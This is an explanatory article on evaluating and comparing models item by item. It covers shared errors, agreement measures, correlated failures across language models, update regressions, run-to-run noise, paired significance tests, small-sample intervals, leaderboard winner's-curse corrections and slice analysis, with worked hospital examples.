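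The same temptation applies to test conditions. When OpenAI published its results for GPT-6 Astra, Fortune (2026) found a note that the scores were "the maximum at any effort". Effort is a setting that controls how much work the model puts into an answer. Two Stanford researchers told the magazine that companies can quickly rerun evaluations under different conditions, and that this helps their marketing. OpenAI disclosed the rule, but a customer who runs the model at one setting may not get all of those scores.

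It is safest to choose the metric in advance. Before the final test, the evaluators write down the main metric, the error costs it is based on, how they will set the threshold, and the settings for each model. They can still report other metrics afterwards, as long as they use the main one to choose between the models. If the main metric turns out to be unsuitable, for example because a model flags nothing and its precision is undefined, they can replace it if they disclose the change and report both results.

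Choosing the metric in advance works less well when the evaluator is also the seller. A company that has seen its model do well on recall in earlier tests can commit to recall in advance and still be choosing the metric that flatters its model. The buyer should therefore decide how heavily to weight each type of error. Readers of a published comparison can apply their own weights to the item-level results.

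A hospital that has settled on a cost ratio of 10 can choose A over C for the patients in the test. It still can't choose between A and B, because they tie on expected cost and every other metric computed from the matrix. Their ROC curves might differ, since ROC curves use the predicted probabilities, but even identical curves wouldn't mean that A and B miss the same patients.

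## Comparing two models answer by answer

To find out whether A and B fail on the same patients, the hospital has to compare their item-level results case by case. Suppose it finds that they share 30 of their 100 errors each:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 830 | 70 |
| A wrong | 70 | 30 |

Two error rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, set only these limits on the overlap:

max(0, *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1) ≤ share of items both get wrong ≤ min(*p*₁, *p*₂)

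For A and B, this gives the range of 0 to 100 items mentioned earlier. For other pairs, the confusion matrices can narrow the range. Based on accuracy alone, A and C could share up to 90 errors. But A has only 20 misses and C has only 30 false alarms, so they can share at most 20 misses and 30 false alarms, or 50 errors in total.

The models disagree on 140 items, or 14% of the test. B is right on 70 of A's 100 errors, so a hospital that ran both models would see a disagreement for 70% of A's mistakes. On the other 30, both models give the same wrong answer. At least one model is right on 970 items, so always picking the right model would give 97% accuracy. This is the ceiling for any system that chooses between the two answers, and a real system has to choose without knowing which is correct.

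### How much overlap to expect by chance

If the errors of A and B were unrelated, B would fail on about 10% of the items that A gets wrong, which is 10 items. They share three times as many. (Calculating separately for positives and negatives raises the expected number to about 11, because both models fail more often on positives.)

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency to compare image-recognition networks with people. It is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, applied to whether each answer is right or wrong:

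observed agreement = share of items that both get right or both get wrong = 0.86

expected agreement = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

error consistency = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22

Unrelated errors would give a value of 0, and a value of 1 means that the models fail on exactly the same items. If A and B shared no errors, the value would be −0.11. The original paper calls the 0.86 "observed error overlap", although most of it comes from the 830 items that both models got right.

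Geirhos and colleagues found that the networks agreed with one another more than people did, while agreement between networks and people was close to chance on two of the three sets of altered images. Some of these sets had only 160 images, which is few for this measure. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval for A and B runs from about 0.13 to 0.31. With 160 items and the same proportions, it would widen to about 0 to 0.44. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) similarly concluded from published values that the gap between humans and machines is probably real, but that the measure is too noisy to separate one model from another.

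A lower correlation between errors doesn't always mean fewer shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula, where *ρ* is the correlation:

share both get wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

For A and B, *ρ* is 0.22, the same as their error consistency because their error rates are equal. If the hospital replaced B with a model that is wrong 20% of the time but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.10 with A's, A and the new model would share 32 errors, compared with 30 for A and B.

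Gorbett and colleagues saw something similar when they had 15 open language models judge whether claims were true, using simple classifiers called probes to read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A buyer who wants a second model as a check should therefore count the errors the two models share rather than just pick a different developer.

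### Different wrong answers

When there are only two classes, two models that are both wrong must have given the same answer, but with more classes their answers can differ. In the earlier example with five patients, models 1 and 2 both misdiagnosed patients 1 and 5, but disagreed with each other on both. Error consistency counts both cases as agreement, although a doctor who saw the two models' diagnoses would notice the conflict.

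Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure that counts these cases as disagreement. They call it Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. It also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option:

observed agreement = average over items of the sum, over all options, of (model 1's probability × model 2's probability)

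chance agreement = *c*₁*c*₂ + (1 − *c*₁)(1 − *c*₂) × average of 1 / (number of options − 1)

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the average probabilities the models give the correct option. If only the final answers are available, the chosen option gets a probability of 1. Models 1 and 2 gave the same diagnosis to one of the five patients, so their observed agreement is 0.20. Each was right about two patients, so the chance agreement is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 × ½ = 0.34. Their CAPA is therefore −0.21, whereas their error consistency is +0.17. Five patients are far too few to conclude anything about the models, but the example shows that the choice of measure can change the sign of the result.

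### How often language models fail together

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. They used answers from two public leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
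| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared company and architecture. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA among 130 models, comparing only models from different developers.

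In the HELM data, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. Such an unusually close match doesn't prove that the models have a common origin, but a buyer who wants two independent opinions should ask whether they do.

The figures for random choice are probably too low, since some wrong options are more tempting than others and models may favor certain positions in the list. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) therefore used a baseline that preserves each model's tendency to pick certain wrong options. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated chance agreement from how often other models picked the same wrong answer to the same question. That baseline is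 good for finding unusually similar pairs of models, but it is less suitable for deciding whether a second model will catch the first one's errors, because it counts mistakes common to all models as chance agreement.

Tieman and Markou also separate how often both models are wrong when at least one is from how often they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For A and B, the first quantity is 30/170, or 18%, compared with about 5% if their errors were unrelated. The second is 100% because there are only two classes. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) reports the first quantity for language models that classified documents. It averaged 52% in one task, where unrelated errors would have given about 13%, and 63% in another. Between these models and RoBERTa, an older kind of language model, it was 24% and 27%.

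Even with this much overlap, a group of models often includes one that is right when the best model is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models on a mix of fairly easy benchmarks and on the harder MMLU-Pro. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also tested 15.

| Test | Best single model | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of easier benchmarks | 92.3% | 96.7% |
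| MMLU-Pro | 85.0% | 97.0% |
| Colombian law | 90.5% | 98.4% |

The last column makes the models look more complementary than they are. If 15 models guessed at random on four-option questions, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. In the Colombian test, models that got the same question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a majority vote did worse than the best single model.

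Pairwise overlaps also don't determine how often every model in a group fails on the same item. If a third model made 100 errors and shared 30 with A and 30 with B, all three could be wrong together on 0 to 30 items. Chen found that 67 models all failed on 5.2% of the problems in a mathematics test, more than twice the rate predicted from their pairwise correlations, though this figure is imprecise because it comes from only 17 problems. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models used as judges were all wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been unrelated, the expected number would have been less than one.

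Some shared errors come from mistakes in the answer key, since every good model will appear to fail an item whose listed answer is wrong. But such mistakes don't seem to explain most shared errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models to estimate quantities and found that they tended to err on the same items in the same direction. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, and removing them changed the average error per item by only 5.3%. If the test is small enough, reading the items that every model fails is still a quick way to find bad labels.

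### Items that an update breaks

The two-by-two table is just as useful when the second model replaces the first. If B were an update of A, accuracy would stay at 90%, but 70 cases that A classified correctly would now be wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on image recognition, calls these negative flips. The 70 cases in which B corrects A are positive flips.

Papers use different denominators for negative flips, so their percentages can be hard to compare:

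- *Positive-Congruent Training* divides by all items, which gives 70/1,000, or 7%.
- Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the items that the old model got right, which gives 70/900, or 7.8%.
- *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) also reports the share of the new model's errors that are negative flips, which is 70/100, or 70%.

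The last figure is useful for comparing updates of different quality, since a new model with few errors can't have many negative flips. It also shows that the old model was right in most of the cases B got wrong.

Later work found flips even when developers only compress a model so that it needs less memory or computation. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) found that answers changed from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right, so accuracy barely changed. *MUSCLE* (2024) trained new versions to stay compatible with old ones, which cut negative flips by 40% in the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. The method helped much less when the new version was far better than the old one.

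If updates broke only answers that the old model was unsure about, a company could check just those. Sheng and Lu tested this on six updates of open models. For the five updates between models of similar strength, the old model's low confidence was a fairly good predictor of broken answers on MMLU-Pro, with an AUC between 0.74 and 0.84. On a small set of programming tasks, the AUC was between 0.44 and 0.64, often no better than guessing. A company that depends on generated code will therefore have to rerun its own test items after an update.

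### Which differences are noise

Often, many of these differences are due to chance. A language model may answer the same question differently on the next run, and a classifier retrained from another random starting point will make somewhat different errors. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) compared different sizes of BERT, an early language model. The largest version did worse than the next size down on 4.5% of items and better on 7%. But two copies of the smaller model that differed only in the random seed of their final training stage disagreed on about 8% of items, even though their accuracies differed by only 0.1 percentage points.

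Zhong and colleagues trained 50 copies of each model size to separate real differences from chance. They calculated how often each size got each item right. They then formed two groups, each with half of the small models and half of the large ones, so any difference between the groups was due to chance. Real differences between sizes had to exceed this baseline. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the largest model was truly worse than the smallest on at least 4% of items, although its overall accuracy was 10 points higher. Wrong labels explained only part of this. When the researchers checked the items where the largest model was most clearly worse, they judged 66% of the labels correct, compared with 86% for other items.

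For language models, evaluators can simply ask each question several times. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variation between two models into a part caused by random answers and a part caused by differences between questions. The same idea gives a simple check for A and B. If *a* and *b* are their true success rates on an item, and the runs are independent, then

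average of (*a* − *b*)² = disagreement between A and B − average disagreement between two runs of the same model

Suppose two runs of the same model disagree on 6% of items, for both A and B, while A and B disagree with each other on 14%. The extra 8 percentage points could come from 80 items that one model always gets right and the other never does, or from smaller gaps on more items. If two runs of the same model also disagreed on 14%, A and B would have the same success rate on every item. Rerunning also helps interpret the error consistency of 0.22. Two runs of A that each made 100 errors and disagreed on 6% of items would have an error consistency of only 0.67, so 1 is not a realistic maximum.

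In the comparisons Wang collected, random variation from run to run usually accounted for more of the difference between two models than stable differences between questions did. On one mathematics test, the stable differences typically accounted for less than a fifth of the variation. A list of the questions that only one model got right in a single run will therefore include many whose results would change on the next run.

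Two runs per model are enough to estimate the total noise, but identifying which items changed takes more runs. With 10 runs per version, the standard error of a change in an item's success rate can be as high as 22 percentage points. With 50 runs it is at most 10 points, so the 20-point change that Xu and Wu required in their study of OpenAI updates was at least two standard errors.

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) ran each model 10 times on each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro items. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, average accuracy rose by 2.8 points, while 306 items improved and 254 got worse by the study's criterion. That lenient criterion counted any change of at least two correct answers in ten, which an item with a steady 50% success rate would show about half the time by chance. But the median change among the flagged items was 90 points. Such an item would change that much by chance only about once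 in 25,000 comparisons, so most of the large changes must be real.

Cacioli also randomly swapped the version labels and found that 254 losses were within the range this produced. This means that losses were not unusually common relative to gains. It does not show that the losses were noise, because the test seems to have randomized only the direction of each item's change and not its size. Flipping a coin to decide the direction of each of the 560 changed items gives the same upper limit, 299 losses.

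Single runs did poorly at finding the changed items. When Cacioli compared single runs with the repeated runs for an update of Llama, the single runs missed 179 of the 425 items that had reliably changed, and 83 of the 329 changes they flagged were not reliable.

A classifier like A or B normally gives the same answer every time it sees the same case, so rerunning it won't reveal any noise. Retraining it might, but that noise matters only for some questions. A researcher who claims that B's training method is better needs to test several trained copies, because one good copy may be luck. The hospital, however, is buying one particular copy of B. If that copy misses a certain kind of patient, it will keep missing such patients, even if the cause was an unlucky random seed.

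## Checking that a difference or a ranking is more than chance

C got 910 of the 1,000 cases right and A got 900, but the hospital is buying a model for future patients, and A might have come out ahead on another 1,000 cases from the same source. How likely that is depends on the discordant items, which are the cases that only one of the two models gets right. Suppose only C is right on 65 cases and only A on 55, while on the other 880 both models are right or both are wrong.

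### C's one-point lead

Give each case a value of +1 if only C is right, −1 if only A is right, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is C's lead, 0.01 or one percentage point. Its standard error is the typical amount by which the lead would vary from one random sample of cases to the next:

paired standard error = √(variance of the values / number of cases) = √(0.12 / 1,000) = 0.011

The standard error of 1.1 points is larger than the lead. The 95% confidence interval, the lead plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from −1.1 to +3.1 points. If evaluators repeated the test on many fresh samples, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true difference.

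Someone who has only the two accuracies must calculate a standard error for each model and combine them:

standard error of one accuracy = √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of cases)

unpaired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_C²) = 0.013

This gives 1.3 points instead of 1.1. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the paired version whenever two language models have answered the same questions, and describes the gain in precision as "free". The gain comes from questions that are hard for both models, because subtracting one score from the other cancels out the shared difficulty.

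A cruder method is to check whether the two models' separate intervals overlap. *Don't Pass@𝑘*, which deals with repeated runs on small mathematics tests, recommends declaring a difference only when the intervals don't overlap. This rule rarely gives false positives, but it misses many real differences. For models like A and C, it requires a lead of about 3.6 points, whereas the paired calculation requires only 2.1.

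McNemar's test answers the same question using only the 120 discordant items. If the models were equally accurate, these should split roughly evenly, like coin tosses:

McNemar statistic = (65 − 55)² / (65 + 55) = 0.83

This gives a p-value of about 0.36, meaning that equally accurate models would produce a split at least this uneven in roughly 36% of samples, so C's lead could easily be luck. An exact calculation with coin tosses gives 0.41.

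That doesn't prove the models equally accurate, since the interval also allows for C being three points better. Even the exact tie between A and B, with 70 discordant items each way, leaves room for a true difference of 2.3 points in either direction. Miller gives a formula for how many items a test needs. With the usual 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, it comes to

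items needed = 7.85 × variance of the item differences / (smallest difference worth detecting)²

The hospital would need about 9,400 cases to detect a one-point difference between models that disagree as often as A and C. With 1,000 cases, it can reliably detect a difference of about three points.

### Two large differences inside a small one

C's lead looks very different once the hospital separates the positive cases from the negative ones.

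| | Only A right | Only C right | A's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 positives | 45 | 5 | +40 points | +29 to +51 |
| 900 negatives | 10 | 60 | −5.6 points | −7.3 to −3.8 |

McNemar's test gives a p-value below one in a million in both rows. A is clearly better at finding the disease, and C at clearing healthy patients. The two differences nearly cancel in the overall accuracy, which is why the first test detected no difference.

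Evaluators should therefore test the difference on the metric they chose beforehand. At the hospital's cost ratio of 10, A's errors do less harm than C's, by the equivalent of 350 false alarms. The paired formula still applies if each case is valued at the difference in cost between the two models' answers. It gives a standard error of 70 and an interval from about 210 to 490. That interval is well above zero, so the hospital can conclude that A is better on cost, although it can't tell the models apart on accuracy.

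### Related cases and repeated runs

These formulas assume that the cases are independent. Suppose the 1,000 cases were really two scans each from 500 patients, and that each model always did equally well on both scans of a patient. The second scan would add no information, and the standard error of C's lead would rise from 1.1 to 1.5 points. Evaluators can allow for this by adding up the deviations within each patient before squaring them:

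clustered standard error = √(sum over groups of (sum within the group of (difference − average difference))²) / number of items

Miller compared ordinary and clustered standard errors for single scores, using Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one 0.44. On MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in several languages, they were 1.62 and 0.86. On RACE-H, another reading test, the two errors were nearly the same.

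He also invents two models to show how this can change a decision. The first leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics test with 5,000 questions. The second leads by 3.1 points on a programming test with 164 questions and by 2.7 points on MGSM. A buyer who counted the wins would choose the second model, but after pairing and clustering, only the first model's lead can be distinguished from chance.

Asking a language model each question several times helps in a different way:

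variance of the average score = (variance between items + average variance within items / runs per item) / number of items

More runs per question reduce only the part of the variance that comes from randomness in the model's answers. If the success rates on the questions are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, a second run cuts the total variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but more runs can never cut it by more than two thirds. In another of Miller's examples, a test with 198 questions can reliably detect a difference of 13.2 points with one run per question and 7.5 points with ten. The evaluators must first average the ten scores for each question. If they treat the scores as separate questions, they repeat the mistake made with the scans.

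Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to make the answers less random. On a true-or-false test, a model that gets one question right 60% of the time and another right 40% of the time may, at a temperature of 0, always get the first right and the second wrong. This removes the randomness within questions, but in his example it triples the variance between questions, which extra runs can't reduce.

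Whether to count the choice of questions as a source of uncertainty depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which concerns only the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which concerns all questions like them. Model A always gives the same answer to the same case, so its benchmark accuracy is exactly 90% and needs no interval. The hospital, however, cares about generalized accuracy. A company that reruns the same fixed set of tasks every night may care more about benchmark accuracy. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy while their generalized accuracies remain indistinguishable.

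NIST also tried a generalized linear mixed model on results from 22 language models. The method estimates each language model's ability and each question's difficulty together. Its intervals for generalized accuracy were narrower than those from simple averages, but it needs more assumptions about the data.

### When the test is small

Multiplying a standard error by 1.96 relies on the central limit theorem, according to which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell-shaped normal distribution. Miller recommends this approach for tests with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that many of the newer benchmarks have only tens or hundreds of items, because expert-written tasks are expensive. On a test with 20 questions, the approximation can produce nonsense:

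| Correct answers | Normal approximation | Wilson interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% | 84% to 99.9% |
| 19 of 20 | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% | 76% to 99% |

A perfect score on 20 questions doesn't prove that a model never fails, and no model can be right 105% of the time. For an accuracy *a* on *n* items, the Wilson interval is

(*a* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

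The Bayesian interval is the middle 95% of a beta distribution with parameters 1 + the number of correct answers and 1 + the number of wrong answers. This distribution comes from treating every accuracy between 0% and 100% as equally likely at first, then updating on the results.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of small tests of models whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 items, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals did better, especially on smaller tests. The Bayesian method had an advantage because the simulation drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. But the Wilson interval also did well without that assumption. When the researchers drew the accuracies from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were generally no worse than those from the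 normal approximation.

Paired comparisons have the same problem. Suppose two models take a 20-item test, and one of them wins all five discordant items (those that only one model gets right). The normal approximation gives an interval from 5 to 45 points, which excludes zero and so suggests a real difference. But the exact version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.06, the chance that five coin tosses all come up the same. That test can't reach the usual 5% threshold with fewer than six discordant items. Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian method that accounts for the pairing, and they found that clustered standard errors are also unreliable on small tests.

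To get an interval for a metric such as F1, which isn't a simple average, you can add one to each of the four counts in the confusion matrix, draw thousands of plausible matrices from the resulting distribution, and compute the metric for each. This gives model A's F1 of 0.62 an interval of about 0.54 to 0.68.

The two intervals barely differ for A's overall accuracy. The normal interval runs from 88.1% to 91.9% and the Wilson interval from 88.0% to 91.7%. But even a test with 1,000 cases can be small for the measure that matters most, because A's recall depends on only 100 patients. The Wilson interval takes one line of code and works at any sample size, so there is little reason not to use it.

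Official guidance doesn't settle the argument. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments on a draft about benchmark evaluations by the end of March 2026. The draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science accepts either of these or Bayesian intervals, and asks evaluators to run several trials per item and, where possible, to work out beforehand how many items they need.

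Prompts and settings, like thresholds, need tuning on items that are not in the final test. As a starting point, the network suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. The smaller test set makes the estimate less precise. On 250 cases, the standard error of C's lead would be 2.2 points instead of 1.1. But tuning on the final test items inflates the score, and an ordinary confidence interval doesn't correct for that.

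### The winner's curse

The same thing happens when people compare many models and keep the best. If ten models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, are tested on 1,000 cases, each score will have a standard error of about 0.9 points. Some models will score above 90% by chance and others below. The top score will average about 91.5%, although no model is really better than 90%. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

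| Equally good models | Average inflation of the top score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 points |
| 10 | 1.5 points |
| 40 | 2.0 points |
| 100 | 2.4 points |

The inflation is smaller when the models' errors overlap, because luck raises or lowers all their scores together. If the correlation between their scores were 0.3, the inflation for ten models would be 1.2 points.

Pairwise tests also mislead after such a selection. Among the ten equal models, the best and worst scores differ by 2.9 points on average, but in a test meant for two models chosen in advance, a difference of only 2.6 points is significant. More than half the time, this test would wrongly show that the top model beats the bottom one. There are 45 possible pairs, so a cautious evaluator would require a p-value below 0.05/45, or about 0.001. The best remedy for the inflated score is to retest the winner on fresh cases, since its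 luck on the first set doesn't carry over.

### How much luck there is at the top of a leaderboard

Leaderboards seldom have fresh cases available. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the inflation from the item-level results instead. ("SOTA" is short for "state of the art".) They call their method RULER, and it uses a bootstrap, which estimates how much a result would vary by repeatedly resampling the data. It works as follows:

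1. Draw a random sample of tasks from the benchmark, allowing repeats. For a benchmark with *N* tasks, the sample has *N*^0.9 tasks, which is 268 out of 500. Every model keeps its own results on the sampled tasks, so the overlap between their errors stays intact.
2. Rank the models by their scores on this sample.
3. For each position in the ranking, take the model that landed there and subtract its score on the full benchmark from its score on the sample. At first place, the result is mostly positive, because the model that comes first has usually been lucky in the draw.
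4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the results for each position.
5. Multiply the average by √(sample size / *N*), since a smaller sample is noisier than the full benchmark, and subtract the result from the published score at that position.

Drawing fewer than *N* tasks in each bootstrap sample matters because the gaps on the leaderboard are partly due to luck. An ordinary bootstrap takes the observed gap as the true one, so when a half-point lead is lucky, it underestimates how easily the two models could swap places. Smaller samples add enough noise to reverse such narrow gaps, but not wide ones.

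The resamples also show how often each model lands at each rank. Xu and colleagues use these frequencies to calculate, for each model, a range of ranks that covers at least 80% of its results. They then go down the leaderboard and put models in the same tier as long as all their ranges have at least one rank in common.

Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from 12 open-source projects. In February 2026, its leaderboard had 173 entries, each a language model combined with the software that lets it work on code. Two entries, both using Claude 4.5 Opus, shared first place with 79.2%. RULER lowers both by 0.90 points, to 78.3%. The estimated inflation for first place alone is 1.12 points, but tied entries receive the average for the places they share. Each of the two leaders came first in about 30% of the resamples, and the third-placed entry came first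 in 26%. The leading tier contains thirteen entries.

The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. This comparison is rough, because luck probably inflated each previous record too, and the amount may have differed from the inflation in early 2026. Still, an increase of half a point on 500 tasks means two or three more solved problems, which is weak evidence of a better system.

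Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. In 12 of the benchmarks, the leading tier had more than one model.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Corrected | Models in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |
| Tau2 Airline (customer service) | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
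| WildBench (user requests) | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |

To check the correction, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark in half at random 200 times, ranked the models on one half and rescored them on the other. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score across the benchmarks from 2.38 points to 0.73. On SWE-bench Verified, it reduced the error for first place from 1.96 points to 0.18, but it overcorrected for second place, turning an overstatement of 0.66 points into an understatement of 0.72.

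They also simulated benchmarks modeled on SWE-bench Verified, so they knew each model's true success rate. RULER cut the average inflation in the winner's score from 1.41 points to 0.21, while an ordinary bootstrap reduced it to 0.46. A typical corrected score was still about 1.6 points from the truth, compared with 2.0 without correction, because much of the random error remained.

RULER's mathematical guarantee assumes that tasks are independent and that models fall into groups of exactly equal ability with clear gaps between the groups. Real models don't fall into such groups, and RULER can subtract too much when one model is far ahead. In a simulated contest between models with 50% and 60% success rates, the true inflation was less than 0.01 points, but RULER subtracted 0.18.

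The size of the leading tier depends heavily on the settings. If the ranges must cover 95% of the results instead of 80%, the tier on SWE-bench Verified grows from 13 entries to 24. If tasks from the same software project rise and fall together, it shrinks to 4. The inflation estimate for first place barely changes in the second case, so it is more trustworthy than the tier's size.

Adding tasks would reduce the inflation slowly, because halving it takes about four times as many tasks. Xu and colleagues estimate that SWE-bench Verified would need roughly 2,500 tasks to reduce the winner's expected inflation to half a point.

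The benchmark also had problems that adding tasks would not have fixed. Epoch AI reported in *SWE-bench Verified*, in September 2026, that OpenAI had judged in February that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Leaked problems raise scores and faulty tests lower them, so it isn't clear whether 79.2% is too high or too low. Resampling the 500 tasks can't reveal these errors, because the samples contain the same leaked problems and faulty tests. Adding more tasks with the same faults would narrow the interval without correcting the score.

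## Finding the groups of cases where each model fails

Models A and B disagree on 140 of the 1,000 cases, and the hospital wants to know what those 140 have in common. Suppose the cases came from two sites, and someone recorded which site each came from.

| | Site 1 (800 cases) | Site 2 (200 cases) | Both sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's errors | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| B's errors | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| A's accuracy | 92.5% | 80.0% | 90% |
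| B's accuracy | 88.1% | 97.5% | 90% |

Each site is a slice, a subset of test items that share a property. Model A does better at site 1 and model B does better at site 2, and the two differences cancel in the overall accuracy. Chance alone is unlikely to explain either difference, since McNemar's test gives a p-value below 0.001 for site 1 and below one in a million for site 2.

### When the mix of cases changes

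The tie holds only for the mix of sites in this test. For any other mix,

accuracy = sum over slices of (share of cases in the slice × accuracy on the slice)

A buyer should compare the models using the deployment mix, which is the share of each kind of case where the model will be used. If half of the future patients came from site 2, B would be right 92.8% of the time and A 86.3%. The models tie when site 2 supplies 20% of the cases, as it does in the test. B is more accurate above that share and A below it, so the hospital only needs to know whether site 2 will supply more or less than 20% of its cases.

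The formula assumes that accuracy within each slice stays the same, which may not be true if site 2 buys a new scanner. Each slice also needs enough cases to estimate its accuracy. With 200 cases, the 95% interval for A's accuracy at site 2 runs from 74% to 85%. Recall is much less certain if only 20 of those cases have the disease. A model that finds 16 of the 20 has a recall of 80%, with an interval from 58% to 92%.

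A hospital that can't predict its mix could compare worst-slice scores, which are 80% for A and 88.1% for B. A model's accuracy can't fall below its worst-slice score under any mix of these two sites, provided its accuracy at each site stays the same. But this score ignores how common the worst slice is, and it tends to fall by chance as the number of slices grows. A model that is truly 90% accurate on each of ten slices, with 100 cases per slice, will on average score about 85% on its worst one. Worst-slice scores are therefore comparable only between models tested on the same slices.

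### Winning every slice and losing overall

Sometimes an overall comparison reverses in every slice of the data, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (Yang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known medical case. One treatment for kidney stones had the higher recovery rate overall, but the other did better for both patients with small stones and those with large ones.

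This can't happen with accuracy when two models take the same test. Each site has the same weight for both models, so a model that is ahead at every site is also ahead overall. Precision is different because it divides by the number of alarms, and each model raises its own alarms. Here are the correct alarms of two more invented models, D and E:

| | D | E |
|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 9 of 10 (90%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
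| Site 2 | 50 of 100 (50%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Both sites | 59 of 110 (54%) | 84 of 110 (76%) |

D has the higher precision at each site but the lower precision overall, because most of its alarms come from site 2, where both models do badly. If D and E were tested on the same cases, overall precision is the better guide. Both raise 110 alarms, but E finds 25 more positive cases. D's 90% precision at site 1 looks good only because D flagged just ten cases there and missed at least 71 positives that E found.

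F1 can reverse in the same way, and balanced accuracy can too if the sites have different shares of positives. Recall and expected cost per case can't reverse, because their denominators don't depend on the model.

Accuracy can rank two models in the wrong order when they are tested on different questions. Suppose model A answers 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones correctly, while model B answers 90% and 50%. If A's developer tests it on half easy and half hard questions, A scores 77.5%. If B's developer tests it on 90% easy questions and 10% hard ones, B scores 86%. A reader who knows each model's accuracy on easy and hard questions can recalculate both scores using the same mix, and A will score higher.

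### A group that the average hid

The best-known example of a hidden slice comes from software that classifies faces as male or female. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) grouped faces by gender and by skin type, measured on a scale from dermatology. In two existing face benchmarks, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin, so a system could do badly on darker-skinned people with little effect on its average score.

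Burnell and colleagues cite a face classifier with 90% accuracy that misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women but only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. If darker-skinned women made up 7% of a test set and the classifier misclassified 0.8% of everyone else, its overall accuracy would be about 97%, and few buyers would check how it did on each group.

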